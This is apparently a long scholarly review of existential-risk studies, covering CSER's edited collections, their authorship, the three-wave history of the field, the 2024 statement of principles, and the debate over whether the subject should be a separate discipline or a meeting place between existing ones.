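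Of the chapters on particular risks, the one on military AI is the most useful for seeing how researchers rank dangers. Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke compared autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, with the use of AI in and around nuclear forces. They judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, given their cost and the number manufacturers could produce. They were much more worried about AI connected with nuclear weapons, because it might pressure commanders to decide too quickly or make the weapons less secure. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, the low figure mentioned earlier. Autonomous weapons would be even less likely to meet a higher threshold.

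The book has some surprising gaps. In the *Preface*, Rees (2023) calls COVID-19 a wake-up call, but no chapter is mainly about natural pandemics, and the biology chapter deals with the misuse of new technology. Nuclear war comes up in the history and in the chapter on military AI but has no chapter of its own. The editors admit that the coverage is "nowhere near fully comprehensive", but they describe the book as the first interdisciplinary survey of the subject since Bostrom and Ćirković's in 2008. They also report that researchers on environmental risks and researchers on technological risks were already drifting apart, a problem that an introductory book can't do much about.

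### An anthology for researchers

*An Anthology of Global Risk* followed in 2024. It is more than twice as long, at 718 pages, and much more demanding. Beard and Hobson collected 23 research articles, some already published and some new, chiefly for researchers and academics. They added introductions and research highlights to help other readers follow the articles.

Beard and Hobson (2024) begin *Introduction* with the myth of the great flood, in which a single sudden disaster comes from outside and one man survives because he was warned. They think modern writing about catastrophe repeats this pattern, for instance when people imagine surviving a nuclear winter in a bunker or ask which single danger they should fear most. The articles they chose treat disasters as slower, more complex, and partly the result of how societies have organised themselves.

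The anthology has four parts. The first, on history, concepts and norms, includes Beard and Torres's history of the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's criticism of its early assumptions, and Currie's article on how creative the field's science should be. The second, on methods, includes Beard, Rowe and Fox's review of probability estimates, a survey of horizon scanning, Kemp's data set on how long states have lasted, and an account of TERRA, a tool for finding relevant publications.

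In the third part, on what drives the risks, the authors applied such methods to particular cases. Catherine Richards and two engineers, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood, reviewed the published evidence on climate change, food shortages and the collapse of societies, and drew a diagram of how each can lead to the others. Cremer and Jess Whittlestone looked for early warning signs that AI was about to become much more powerful, so that governments would have time to prepare. Aaron Tang and Kemp examined stratospheric aerosol injection and, like Halstead, doubted that it was simply good or bad, because they thought too much depended on the circumstances of its use.

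The last part covers policy. In the final chapter, Kemp and four colleagues ask whether campaigns like the one to withdraw investment from fossil fuels could work against other global risks. They rate each risk on whether the public can see a villain, whether there is a better place to put the money, whether a campaign already exists and how much influence investors have. Climate change does well, while asteroids do very badly because no company is responsible for them. Autonomous weapons fall in between. Five investment firms held about 41% of the shares in Lockheed Martin, a large arms manufacturer, but nobody had yet organised an investor campaign.

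The authors admit that their ratings are subjective. Even so, Beard and Hobson could hardly have found a better example of the value of studying the risks together, because one has to compare several hazards to see which conditions a campaign needs.

The anthology leaves out much that a student would need. It contains nothing by Bostrom and no scientific work from the Cold War on the effects of nuclear weapons, although OAPEN, a library of open-access books, catalogues it as "key texts in the emerging field". The reader therefore meets Cremer and Kemp's criticism without the writings they criticise. The editors took only three papers from the *Futures* issue: those by Avin and colleagues, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, and by Jones, O'Brien and Ryan. Husbands, Craig, Halstead and Kareiva are all missing. The anthology best documents the work of one research centre and people close to it, though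 Beard and Hobson claim that it signals "the establishment of an entirely new field of study".

### Who wrote the three collections

The lists of authors support that reading.

| | *Futures* issue (2018) | *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) | *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers or chapters | 14 | 10 | 23 |
| Different authors | 32 | 19 | 81 |
| Authors who also appear in the anthology | 15 | 7 | – |

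The count of 81 authors makes the anthology look broader than it is. The article on TERRA has 24 authors and a scan of coming developments in bioengineering has 36, and 45 people appear in the book only because they worked on one or both of these. Kemp wrote or co-wrote eight of the 23 chapters and Beard six, and at least one of them is an author on eleven.

The anthology has a list at the back of its 33 contributors and the posts they held in 2024. Five were at CSER, counting one research affiliate, and five were elsewhere at Cambridge, including Rees and the zoologist William Sutherland. Another 22 worked outside the university, in places including Copenhagen, Melbourne, the United Nations and a management consultancy. The list describes the remaining contributor, Gorm Shackelford, only as a former CSER researcher.

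Two thirds of the listed contributors (22) worked outside Cambridge, but at least six of them were former CSER researchers, including Kemp, Rhodes, Richards and Rios Rojas. At least 20 of the 23 chapters have an author who had worked at the centre at some time. By contrast, the centre's staff seem to have written only two of the 14 *Futures* papers, the classification by Avin and colleagues and one by Currie on the governance of geoengineering.

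*The Era of Global Risk* falls between the other two collections. Its editors say that most of the chapters came from researchers affiliated or associated with CSER. Some well-placed outsiders also contributed, including Bronson and NASA's Planetary Defense Officer, Lindley Johnson. Johnson wrote about natural disasters with Lara Mani of CSER and Doug Erwin. Only Jones and Maas wrote papers or chapters for all three collections.

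The contributors' disciplines are more varied than their institutions. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, lists engineers, life scientists, volcanologists, economists, lawyers, philosophers and technical experts on AI among the people who worked on the introductory book. The anthology adds an oceanographer and a computer scientist, and the *Futures* authors included specialists in urban planning. The centre was evidently good at persuading people with different training to write for the same volume, but it was less successful at collecting work developed without its help, or perhaps less interested in doing so.

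### Readers outside Cambridge

It is hard to tell how many people elsewhere use these collections. The best evidence concerns a single paper, Kareiva and Carranza's. Masaryk University in the Czech Republic had it in its course files in spring 2018 and spring 2019, so a lecturer presumably set it as reading. The citation index Scinapse gives it 48 citations, without a date. That is a respectable number for one article, but it doesn't measure use of the other thirteen, and people may well have cited it as a paper on ecology without looking at the rest of the issue.

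The paper also received some press attention. In January 2018, six months before the complete issue appeared, the website ZME Science covered it in *Ignorance is more deadly than evil, despite what blockbusters show* (Micu, 2018). The paper ranks threats to civilisation and discusses *Waterworld*, which made it more likely to attract coverage than a paper on the criminal law of disasters.

There is less evidence of how the two books were received. Scholarly reviews are hard to find, and Open Book Publishers quotes none on its page for Beard and colleagues. The centre introduced the 2023 volume to the public with a panel at the Cambridge Festival. Both books are free to download, which makes them easier to use at poorer universities, and the introduction would suit a first-year course quite well. It is not clear whether lecturers outside Cambridge have put it on their reading lists.

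## The case for a separate discipline

Beard and Hobson call existential-risk studies a new field, and some of their colleagues would like it to become more than that. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, describe programmes such as CSER's A Science of Global Risk as attempts to establish the field as a "rigorous discipline". CSER's researchers have mostly made the case in pieces, and not all of them want separate departments. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

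1. Extreme risks have important features in common, and no existing department studies them together.
2. Methods that work for one extreme risk often work for others.
3. Without institutions of its own, the subject will stay neglected.
4. Existential-risk studies therefore needs its own concepts, methods, degrees and posts.

### Shared features, shared methods and neglect

In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told a British parliamentary committee what extreme risks have in common. Governments have often dealt with floods and terrorist attacks, but an existential catastrophe is unprecedented by definition, since humanity would not have recovered from an earlier one. Extreme risks also affect the whole world and usually involve several systems at once. The centre's researchers compare them using the scheme they published in *Futures*, which is based on critical systems,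 spread and failed containment.

In a pandemic, the disease attacks the human body, travellers carry it between countries, and governments fail to identify it in time. In a climate disaster, greenhouse gases damage agriculture, the global weather system spreads the damage, and conflicting interests stop governments from dealing with it. A virologist and an agricultural scientist could use this scheme to compare problems they would normally describe in different terms.

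The scheme is good evidence for the first premise because it gives the field a concept of its own. The lack of precedents is a weaker reason to group the risks in one field. Researchers on asteroids and on AI both lack past cases, but they have little else in common. Astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate its path decades ahead, whereas nobody can do anything similar for a future AI system.

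Avin and colleagues describe methods that can be used to study several risks. CSER uses structured horizon scanning for threats to ecosystems, and similar expert exercises for biotechnology and the misuse of AI. Some protective measures also apply to more than one risk. A more resilient food system would help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease, so a government could invest in it without knowing which to expect. Beard and Hobson add that methods for exploring many possible futures remove the need to decide which danger is the worst.

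However, that methods can be borrowed so easily is also an argument against a separate discipline. Existential-risk researchers took horizon scanning and the Delphi technique from other fields without having to join them. Specialists in volcanoes or pandemics could presumably borrow from existential-risk studies in the same way.

The best-known evidence of neglect is Bostrom's observation in 2013 that, over three decades, scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Beard and Torres (2024) repeat the comparison in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. It is a rough measure, since a paper on vaccines or nuclear winter may help to prevent extinction without mentioning it.

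Beard and Torres report a better argument from Karin Kuhlemann, the lawyer and philosopher who spoke at the 2018 conference. Problems such as soil erosion and the shortage of fresh water require "multiple wildly different disciplines", and universities seldom organise or fund research across disciplines. In the anthology, Currie adds that existential-risk research needs people to explore many unlikely hypotheses, while the usual scientific incentives favour safer work. A department with its own posts could reward the riskier work, but it could also develop an orthodoxy, as departments often do.

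Neglect may justify something smaller than a discipline. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of CSER, recommends a "joined-up approach" to risk to avoid inefficient specialisation, and a single research centre can provide much of that. Beard and Torres expected the subject to become less neglected as disasters drew attention to it. In 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires disaster planners to assess such risks. If governments and existing departments take up the subject anyway, the third premise weakens.

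### Three waves of research

A discipline also needs an account of what its members have in common. SJ Beard of CSER and Émile Torres (who earlier published as Phil Torres) gave one in their history of the field up to 2020, which became the first chapter of the anthology. They divide the research into three "waves", or paradigms. "Paradigm" is the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a set of concepts and practices. The waves differ in four respects.

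| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of existential risk | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | Loss of a large part of the future's expected value | No single definition; many researchers refer directly to extinction or collapse |
| Values | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Doing the most good, usually with a longtermist outlook | Several ethical views, with more attention to present dangers |
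| Classification | By outcome and by cause | By importance, neglectedness and tractability | By the systems, vulnerabilities and exposures involved |
| Typical methods | Tracing causes; reasoning from humanity's place in history | Expected value, expert surveys, subjective probabilities | Systems analysis, horizon scanning, scenarios |

Beard and Torres start well before the first wave, with novelists and worried scientists. They argue that the idea of human extinction is fairly recent, because most scientists doubted that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Twentieth-century scientists warned about nuclear weapons, pesticides and population growth, but each warning usually traced one chain of events. A nuclear war, for example, would start firestorms, the soot would block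 the sun, and people would starve.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to 2002, when Bostrom published a paper that treated all such dangers as one class. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives the same starting point and uses the word "discipline", but reports only that the discipline "is said to have begun" then.

The first wave combined two views that most people do not hold. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they count the creation of additional happy people as a gain. Someone who holds both views would regard permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom accordingly sorted existential risks by their outcomes:

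- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly.
- In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into something more advanced.
- In a "shriek", they do develop, but only into a narrow and mostly undesirable form.
- In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things we value.

Researchers mostly continued to study these risks by tracing causes, as earlier scientists had done. They also used the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie had defended at length. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born. If 200 billion people ever live, half of them will be among the first 100 billion. If 100 trillion ever live, only one in a thousand will be. A person who reasons as if picked at random from everyone who will ever live should therefore multiply the odds of the smaller total, relative to the larger, by 500. The argument requires no information about any actual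 danger, which makes it attractive in a subject with so little data but is probably also one reason outsiders tend to distrust it.

Effective altruists brought in the second wave after 2009. They chose problems by asking how important each one was, how neglected it was, and how much difference extra work would make (its tractability). According to Beard and Torres, many of them prioritized the safety of very advanced AI because few people were working on it and progress seemed possible, not necessarily because they considered it the most likely cause of catastrophe.

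Second-wave researchers compared options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If an action reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in a million, its expected value would be 8,000 lives, counting only the eight billion people alive today. The method requires a probability for every possible outcome, which the researchers got by surveying experts, building simple models or stating their own best guess. They treated probabilities as degrees of belief that anyone can hold on very little evidence. The same approach led a minority to worry about futures with so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction.

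The third wave grew as people joined from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy. In an early example from 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined research on global catastrophe with the planetary boundaries that Kareiva and Carranza later examined. They asked how much environmental change humanity could adapt to before suffering an irreversible loss.

Kuhlemann also distinguished "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. A sexy risk, such as an asteroid or a hostile AI, is sudden and fits into one discipline. An unsexy one, such as overfishing, builds up slowly from ordinary behaviour, such as making a living and having children. Liu, Lauta and Maas applied three terms from disaster studies to existential risk: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Beard and Torres illustrated the scheme with a huge volcanic eruption, in which the eruption is the hazard, dimmer sunlight around the world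 is the exposure, and the failure of agriculture is the vulnerability. A society that is vulnerable enough might collapse after quite a small shock.

### Whether two paradigms can make one discipline

Beard and Torres wrote their history partly to keep the field united. They say that many scholars have moved between the waves, which are not rival schools, and that no wave replaced the one before it. They hoped readers would see claims that look contradictory as "complementary perspectives on a common problem". In their conclusion, though, they describe the two paradigms that now dominate, effective-altruist longtermism and the systems approach, as "in many ways incompatible".

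They also place themselves "squarely within" the newest paradigm, so this is a history by participants in the dispute. Their criticisms may well be right, but they end their accounts of the first two waves with the limitations of each, and their account of the third with lessons that the whole field should learn from it.

They respond to the problem of incompatibility by saying that the field is still very young and that both paradigms offer valuable insights. This is convincing for methods. A volcanologist can estimate the chance of a huge eruption while a food researcher works out which countries would run out of grain, and anyone estimating the total risk needs both answers.

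The argument is less convincing for values. Kuhlemann holds that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to the people who lived through it, not because of the loss of future lives. On that view, extinction is barely worse than a slightly smaller disaster, whereas Parfit thought it was far worse. The two sides therefore disagree about whether extinction deserves a subject of its own, which is awkward if they are meant to share a discipline.

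The disagreement also affects where money goes. Beard and Torres describe an alternative way of setting priorities that takes account of how widely and how long a danger would be felt, how soon it will arrive and whether humanity can avoid facing it. They say this favours work on climate change over work on more distant technological dangers. Given the same facts, an effective altruist could fund work on the technological danger because fewer people are working on it. A university with money for only one salary could not follow both recommendations.

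This would count against the field by Kuhn's standards, since he thought a mature science normally works within one paradigm at a time. But Kuhn was writing mainly about the natural sciences. Economics and psychology have each had deep disagreements for generations without splitting into separate disciplines, because their members share departments, journals and examinations. Existential-risk studies has far fewer such institutions. Sundaram and Mani find few, if any, journals devoted to it, and CSER's degrees are new. An advocate of a separate discipline could reasonably reply that this is why the field needs more institutions.

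Researchers also move between the paradigms more than the word "incompatible" suggests. Owen Cotton-Barratt helped to write the second wave's definition, then co-wrote a third-wave scheme for preventing, responding to and surviving disasters. The third wave also includes Bostrom's classification of the ways in which new technology could make civilisation vulnerable, although Beard and Torres complain that he still concentrates on the hazard. This overlap supports their claim that the researchers form one community, but it also makes the third wave harder to distinguish from the others.

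### Other versions of the history

Even people who accept the three waves do not always divide the field's work among them in the same way. Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER, follow Beard and Torres's account but place Bostrom's early work in the second wave. Beard lists reasoning with subjective probabilities among the shared assumptions of the first wave in the afterword to the 2023 book, although Beard and Torres call it a method of the second in their chapter. These differences are small, but they suggest that the waves are a convenient way to tell the story rather than a division that anyone would discover independently.

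Beard says in the same afterword that this view of the history is "by no means universally shared", and refers readers to two others. One is in Cremer and Kemp (2021). *Democratising Risk* describes a single "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism, and so covers most of what Beard and Torres divide between the first two waves. Cremer and Kemp saw no coherent alternative to this approach. They knew about the schemes of Avin and colleagues and of Liu, Lauta and Maas, which Beard and Torres treat as central to the third wave, but pointed out that few people used them and that neither offered a new definition of existential risk.

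Cremer and Kemp supported this with citation counts from May 2021. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while the paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas had 24. The comparison favors Bostrom's papers because they had been out much longer, and Cremer and Kemp themselves called it imperfect. Still, if they were right, the field in 2021 had one established paradigm and a few critics, a simpler situation than Beard and Torres describe. It would have been more unified, but around values that Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate from the study of catastrophe.

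The other alternative comes from the historian Thomas Moynihan, who traces the idea of extinction over a much longer period. A central theme of *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a page from the podcast Hear This Idea, is that leading thinkers well into the eighteenth century believed the universe was full of inhabited worlds. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the other visible planets had inhabitants. For people who believed this, the end of humanity on Earth would not have meant the end of everything valuable. Moynihan studies how people came to see extinction as a unique loss, so his history offers little help in deciding which researchers belong to one discipline today.

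*Existential security* (2023) traces the field's outlook to Enlightenment rationalism and to positivism, the view that real knowledge comes only from observation and logic. It also finds that the field engages relatively little with sociology or social theory. This shared outlook gives the field another kind of unity, though not one Beard and Torres would want to celebrate.

### The 2024 statement of principles

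Researchers who disagree about values might still agree on how to behave. On 11 March 2024 CSER published a short statement, "Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival", with 27 named supporters (CSER 2024). At least 13 of them had founded the centre or worked there, including Rees, Price and Tallinn. The others included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. All signed as individuals, not for their organisations.

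The signatories committed to be open and accountable about their evidence and reasoning, especially when they speak as scientists. They also called for humility, contrasting views, and for everyone to have a say in how society responds to a threat. They said that concern for the long term must not mean neglecting present injustice.

To explain why this matters, the signatories recalled two serious mistakes by earlier experts. Some had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die in global famines, and others had warned that humanity was "degenerating". The resulting campaigns greatly harmed people whom the experts thought unfit to make their own decisions about having children. The famine prediction closely matches the one in *The Population Bomb* (1968) by Paul and Anne Ehrlich, whom Beard and Torres include among the field's forerunners, so the signatories were criticising part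 of their own subject's past.

The principles offer little as a common standard for a discipline. They clearly rule out announcing a high probability of extinction and refusing to explain the calculation. But the signatories did not define existential risk, recommend a method, say how much evidence a warning requires or give guidance on what to do when the public and the experts disagree. They also set up no body to deal with breaches. A climate scientist or a historian who had never heard of existential-risk studies could sign the statement without changing anything about their work.

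Another group had been more open about its disagreements in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023), written after a workshop run by CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. The 18 signatories said that they differed over definitions, methods, evidence and ethics, and thought this variety was a strength. They accepted that more variety would make the field somewhat less unified and slower to agree on priorities. Only Beard, Paul Ingram of CSER and Paul Edwards of Stanford signed both documents.

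When the 2023 statement appeared on an effective altruism forum, one reader objected that praise for diversity has no content unless the signatories say which kinds they want and how much. A defender replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because the signatories wanted to start a discussion. The objection also applies to the 2024 principles. Ord and Kemp both signed those, although Cremer and Kemp had named Ord's book *The Precipice* as an example of the techno-utopian approach. Agreement between Ord and Kemp has some value after that dispute, but neither had to give up his definition of existential risk to sign.

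## The case for a meeting place between existing disciplines

Researchers who disagree about what existential risk is can still use one another's results. An estimate of how often very large volcanoes erupt is as useful to someone worried about the next harvest as to someone worried about the next billion years. On this view, existential-risk studies should bring established disciplines together but leave degrees, journals and most jobs within those disciplines. The best arguments for this view come from CSER's researchers, although several of them also call their subject a discipline.

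### Existential risk as a framework

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh came close to this view in their introduction to the *Futures* issue. They doubted that anyone could easily set firm limits on the subject, because some of the risks are still undiscovered. For example, a department of existential risk founded in 1930 would have had little reason to hire a nuclear physicist.

They suggested that people could also use existential risk as a framework for analysing developments in other subjects. A researcher using it asks whether a new technology, government institution or scientific practice makes a disaster for the whole species more or less likely. Halstead did this for geoengineering. An economist could ask the same question about the grain trade without changing departments.

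Some existing organisations had already widened their work in this way. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had started with nuclear weapons, and the Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences at the University of California, Los Angeles. An organisation that has spent decades on one danger can probably take up a second more easily than a new department can build the same expertise.

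However, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw a clear need for dedicated research on sudden disasters, slower chains of events and methods for predicting both, and they offered the framework as an addition to that research. Anyone who wants only a meeting place has to make the stronger claim that established disciplines would do the dedicated research as well.

### The 2017 colloquium at UCLA

The Garrick Institute, part of UCLA's engineering school, opened in 2014 with a $9 million gift from the engineer John Garrick and his wife, Amelia, according to UCLA. In March 2017 it held its first Colloquium on Catastrophic and Existential Risk, for about 40 people. The institute's *Attendees to the First Colloquium On Catastrophic And Existential Risk* lists philosophers, physicists, engineers, lawyers and social scientists among them.

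Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the opening keynote, "The State of Research in Existential Risk". CSER reports that he reviewed recent progress in the field and described the problems that disasters on this scale create for traditional risk analysis. He and Currie later cited the keynote for one of these problems, which is that the threats keep changing because technology changes quickly and affects society in complicated ways. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, but a technology that doesn't exist yet has no such records.

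CSER welcomed the colloquium as a meeting of three communities: specialists in calculating risks, experts on particular dangers such as nuclear war and bioterrorism, and the newer group who study global catastrophes as a class. Jonathan Wiener, an adviser to CSER, spoke about the "tragedy of the uncommons", his term for the tendency to neglect very rare disasters. As Currie summarises, people find it hard to imagine what they have never experienced, and their concern can fall as the number of victims rises. Legal penalties don't help much either, because a catastrophe could destroy the courts that would impose them.

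In UCLA Samueli's *Q&A* (2017), an interview with three of the speakers, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that researchers should work out which scenarios are scientifically plausible and leave the others to science fiction for now. He praised Garrick for pressing people to turn their science and philosophy into something decision makers could use. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a think tank on emerging technologies, went further and said, "Without numbers, you can't make decisions." That is too strong, because governments often decide without them. Demanding numbers can also do harm if it encourages the badly derived estimates that Beard, Rowe and Fox later criticised.

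The speakers did not share a definition of catastrophe either. Albert Carnesale, an engineer and former chancellor of UCLA, observed that some people use "catastrophic" for anything from extinction down to an event that might kill tens of thousands. That lower limit is thousands of times smaller than a tenth of the world's population. People can tolerate such a difference at a meeting of two and a half days, but they would have to settle it before combining their estimates.

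In September 2018 the Garrick Institute, CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute sponsored a one-day workshop for about 30 invited scholars and practitioners. The Garrick Institute's *International Workshop on Quantifying Global Catastrophic Risks* explains that they held it alongside an established international conference on probabilistic safety assessment, a set of methods for estimating how likely complex systems are to fail. This arrangement keeps costs down because many of the specialists are already attending the conference.

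### Currie's argument for creative science

In *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2018), Currie asks what kind of science could cope with unprecedented risks. He distinguishes a "cold" search, in which researchers start with ideas close to what they already believe and work outwards methodically, from a "hot" search, in which they jump to distant ideas, including some that look unlikely or have failed before. Someone who sees 1, 3, 5, 7 and guesses 9 is searching cold, but the sequence might instead be 1 followed by the odd primes, which would make the next number 11. Currie calls a group of researchers creative if it is likely to explore a wide range of answers.

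His next step is to argue that modern science rewards cold searches. He draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who traces the problem to three changes:

- Science became a profession in the nineteenth century, so scientists came to depend on their colleagues' approval.
- After the Second World War, panels of fellow scientists gained more control over funding, and they usually wanted to know in advance what a project would achieve.
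- Laboratories grew, and a leader who gambled on a strange idea now put many junior scientists' careers at risk.

Currie also points to the shortage of academic jobs, citing an estimate in a *Nature* editorial that three or four in a hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post. People facing those odds have good reason to choose a safe topic. They may also fear what Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, calls a "reputation trap", in which a scientist loses colleagues' respect merely by considering a radical idea.

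Currie then argues that existential risks are unusually hard to study by cold searching. Those from new technology have no precedents. Existential risks also involve many interacting systems that nobody can isolate for an experiment. An extreme solar flare, for example, could knock out every satellite, and it is very hard to predict how trade, transport and health care would then affect each other. Researchers also don't know which risks are missing from their list. And they work in public, where one alarming paper might lead to rash policies and a series of false alarms might destroy trust.

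Currie concludes that the incentives are wrong for the task. He calls a science "well adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it under the conditions it faces. He leaves it to later research to design better incentives, but mentions American government grants for exploratory projects and journals that publish any result obtained by sound methods. He also wants safety nets for scientists, because experimenting with funding rules puts their livelihoods at risk.

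The argument is persuasive about incentives, though Currie admits that his list of causes is speculative. It is less persuasive about hot searching itself, because people who jump between distant ideas will have many wrong ones to reject and little evidence to help them do so. Currie also concedes that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

### What this implies for a new discipline

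A new discipline with its own journals and career ladder could easily recreate the conditions Currie complains about. He attributes researchers' caution partly to peer review, a crowded job market, gossip about mavericks and teaching that passes on unspoken assumptions. In a small discipline, the same few people would review the papers, judge the grant applications and sit on the hiring committees. A doctoral student who thought the standard list of risks was mistaken would need the approval of the people who had written it.

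But Currie's list also includes the existing disciplines. Their leading journals favour papers on core topics, so people who work across disciplines often publish in less prestigious places, which hurts their careers. Leaving everyone in their old departments would not change that. Currie also does not oppose a new discipline. He compares existential-risk research to conservation biology, which the biologist Michael Soulé called a "crisis discipline" in 1985. Its members have different training but share a goal, and they must often give advice before the evidence is complete. Conservation biology now has its own journals and degrees, so the comparison supports a separate discipline at least as well as it supports a meeting place.

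Another part of Currie's paper supports the meeting place better. A group can be creative even if all its members search cold, provided they start far enough apart. A volcanologist, a lawyer and a computer scientist can each work methodically on problems their own colleagues respect, and together they will explore a wide range of ideas without any of them having to risk a career on a strange one. If they had all taken the same degree in existential risk, they would probably start much closer together.

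Currie also discusses a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which researchers resemble gamblers choosing between two slot machines. As an invented example, suppose the better machine pays out 60% of the time and a gambler gives up on it after losing the first three plays. If ten gamblers all watch the same three plays, there is a 6.4% chance that they all abandon the better machine, but if each sees only their own three plays, that chance falls to about one in a trillion. Disciplines that meet every two years might therefore search more widely than colleagues who work side by side.

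### Borrowing from disaster studies

The paper on "boring apocalypses" by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas is a good test of what a meeting place can produce. They presented it at the first Cambridge conference, and the University of Copenhagen lists the work of Liu and colleagues under its centres for climate law and disaster research. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), they apply a formula from disaster studies to existential risk:

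risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues describe the hazard as "what kills us" and the vulnerability as "how we die", while exposure brings the two together. Their formula multiplies the three terms, so a risk disappears if any one of them is zero, though they do not put numbers into it. A boring apocalypse is a slow collapse that comes mainly from vulnerability and exposure, with no spectacular event to set it off.

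Suppose a volcanic eruption dims the sunlight and halves the world's grain harvest for one year. If countries have stored three months' worth of grain, people have only nine months' food for the year. If they have stored six months' worth, there is enough for everyone, provided governments can get it to the people who need it. A researcher who studied only the volcano would miss this difference, because the hazard is the same in both cases.

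Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, using ideas from law. Some come from omission, or failing to act, and others from negligence, or acting without proper care. Some are intentional, as when a nuclear power keeps its missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false. The rest are part of being human. The table applies these categories to the eruption.

| Weakness | How it arises | Who could work on it |
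|---|---|---|
| People need food continually | Part of being human | Nobody can remove it |
| There is no warning system for the largest eruptions | Omission | Volcanologists |
| Governments invest too little in foods that could survive a volcanic winter | Omission | Food scientists and finance ministries |
| Much of the world relies on the same few crops | Negligence | Agronomists and trade economists |
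| People distrust the authorities who organise relief | Negligence | Political scientists and disaster planners |

Liu and colleagues mention reliance on a few crops because of engineered crop diseases, but that reliance could also matter in a year without a proper summer. Almost every weakness in the table falls within an existing specialism, as advocates of a meeting place would hope.

Exposure is less useful here because nobody on Earth can move away from dimmer sunlight. It matters more for the smaller eruptions that Mani, Tzachor and Cole studied, since companies can move factories and shipping routes, though they may choose not to. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues accept that people can have legitimate cultural, historical or financial reasons for staying in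 a dangerous place.

The borrowed terms are little help with a hazard that no society could withstand, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. They also greatly widen the subject. The paper's examples of vulnerability and exposure range from flaws in computer chips to overfishing, and almost any serious social problem would seem to qualify. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity makes it harder to design a response.

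Disaster specialists have since taken an interest in the result. The blog post *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster office by Stauffer and colleagues, who looked for hazards that could become global or existential catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

### Who looks after the common problems

The weakness of a meeting place is that researchers may leave it and return to their own disciplines. Currie himself left CSER for a lectureship in sociology, philosophy and anthropology at the University of Exeter. In an interview with CRASSH before he left, he called real engagement across disciplines "often extremely difficult", but said there was plenty of room for it with the right organisation and people. He also planned to keep working with Cambridge colleagues on creativity in science. Researchers who leave can take the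 subject to new universities, but a philosopher's next promotion may depend on work that interests other philosophers more than existential risk does.

It is also unclear who would do the work that belongs to no single discipline. Specialists could deal with most of the weaknesses in the table, but none of them would ordinarily have compiled it. Every science uses statistics, yet universities still employ statisticians to improve the methods that other researchers apply. Existential-risk studies probably needs some permanent generalists for the same reason. A few research centres could employ them, so the need for them is a good objection to relying on conferences alone but a weaker argument for a whole discipline.

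The most serious objection is that knowledge may not accumulate. Currie's account includes this danger, since a group that loses track of earlier searches can explore widely and still learn little. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) finds that the research is often hard to locate, partly because it has no journal of its own. The paper recommends considering one, but also raises the possibility that an interdisciplinary field should publish in other fields' journals to build connections. Publishing in those journals would suit a meeting place, but it would scatter the papers further.

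Climate research suggests a way round the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change regularly gathers findings from many disciplines into large assessments, while its contributors keep their jobs as oceanographers or economists. Jehn and colleagues propose similar reports on global catastrophic risk. Baum and Barrett had already argued for something similar in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), a paper for the UCLA colloquium. They define an integrated assessment as one that combines several lines of research, usually to help with a practical problem. Such an assessment would let results accumulate without a new discipline, but its contributors would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, a question the guests at UCLA could leave open.

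### Whether other specialists need the field

Disaster and security scholars have seldom said in print whether they need a separate field of existential risk, so the best evidence is what they do. Researchers who study nuclear winter and ecosystem collapse have evidently managed without the new label. Researchers have modelled nuclear winter for decades, with close links to climate science. Jehn and colleagues suggest that this work is largely missing from the literature on global catastrophic risk because it is older and was already a distinct topic. They offer a similar explanation for the shortage of papers on ecosystem collapse.

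Existential-risk studies may depend on existing disciplines more than they depend on it. Cremer and Kemp argue that it has departed from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science, and they want its researchers to adopt the latest risk-assessment methods from other fields. If they are right, making it a separate discipline could widen the gap by giving its researchers less reason to read work from other fields.

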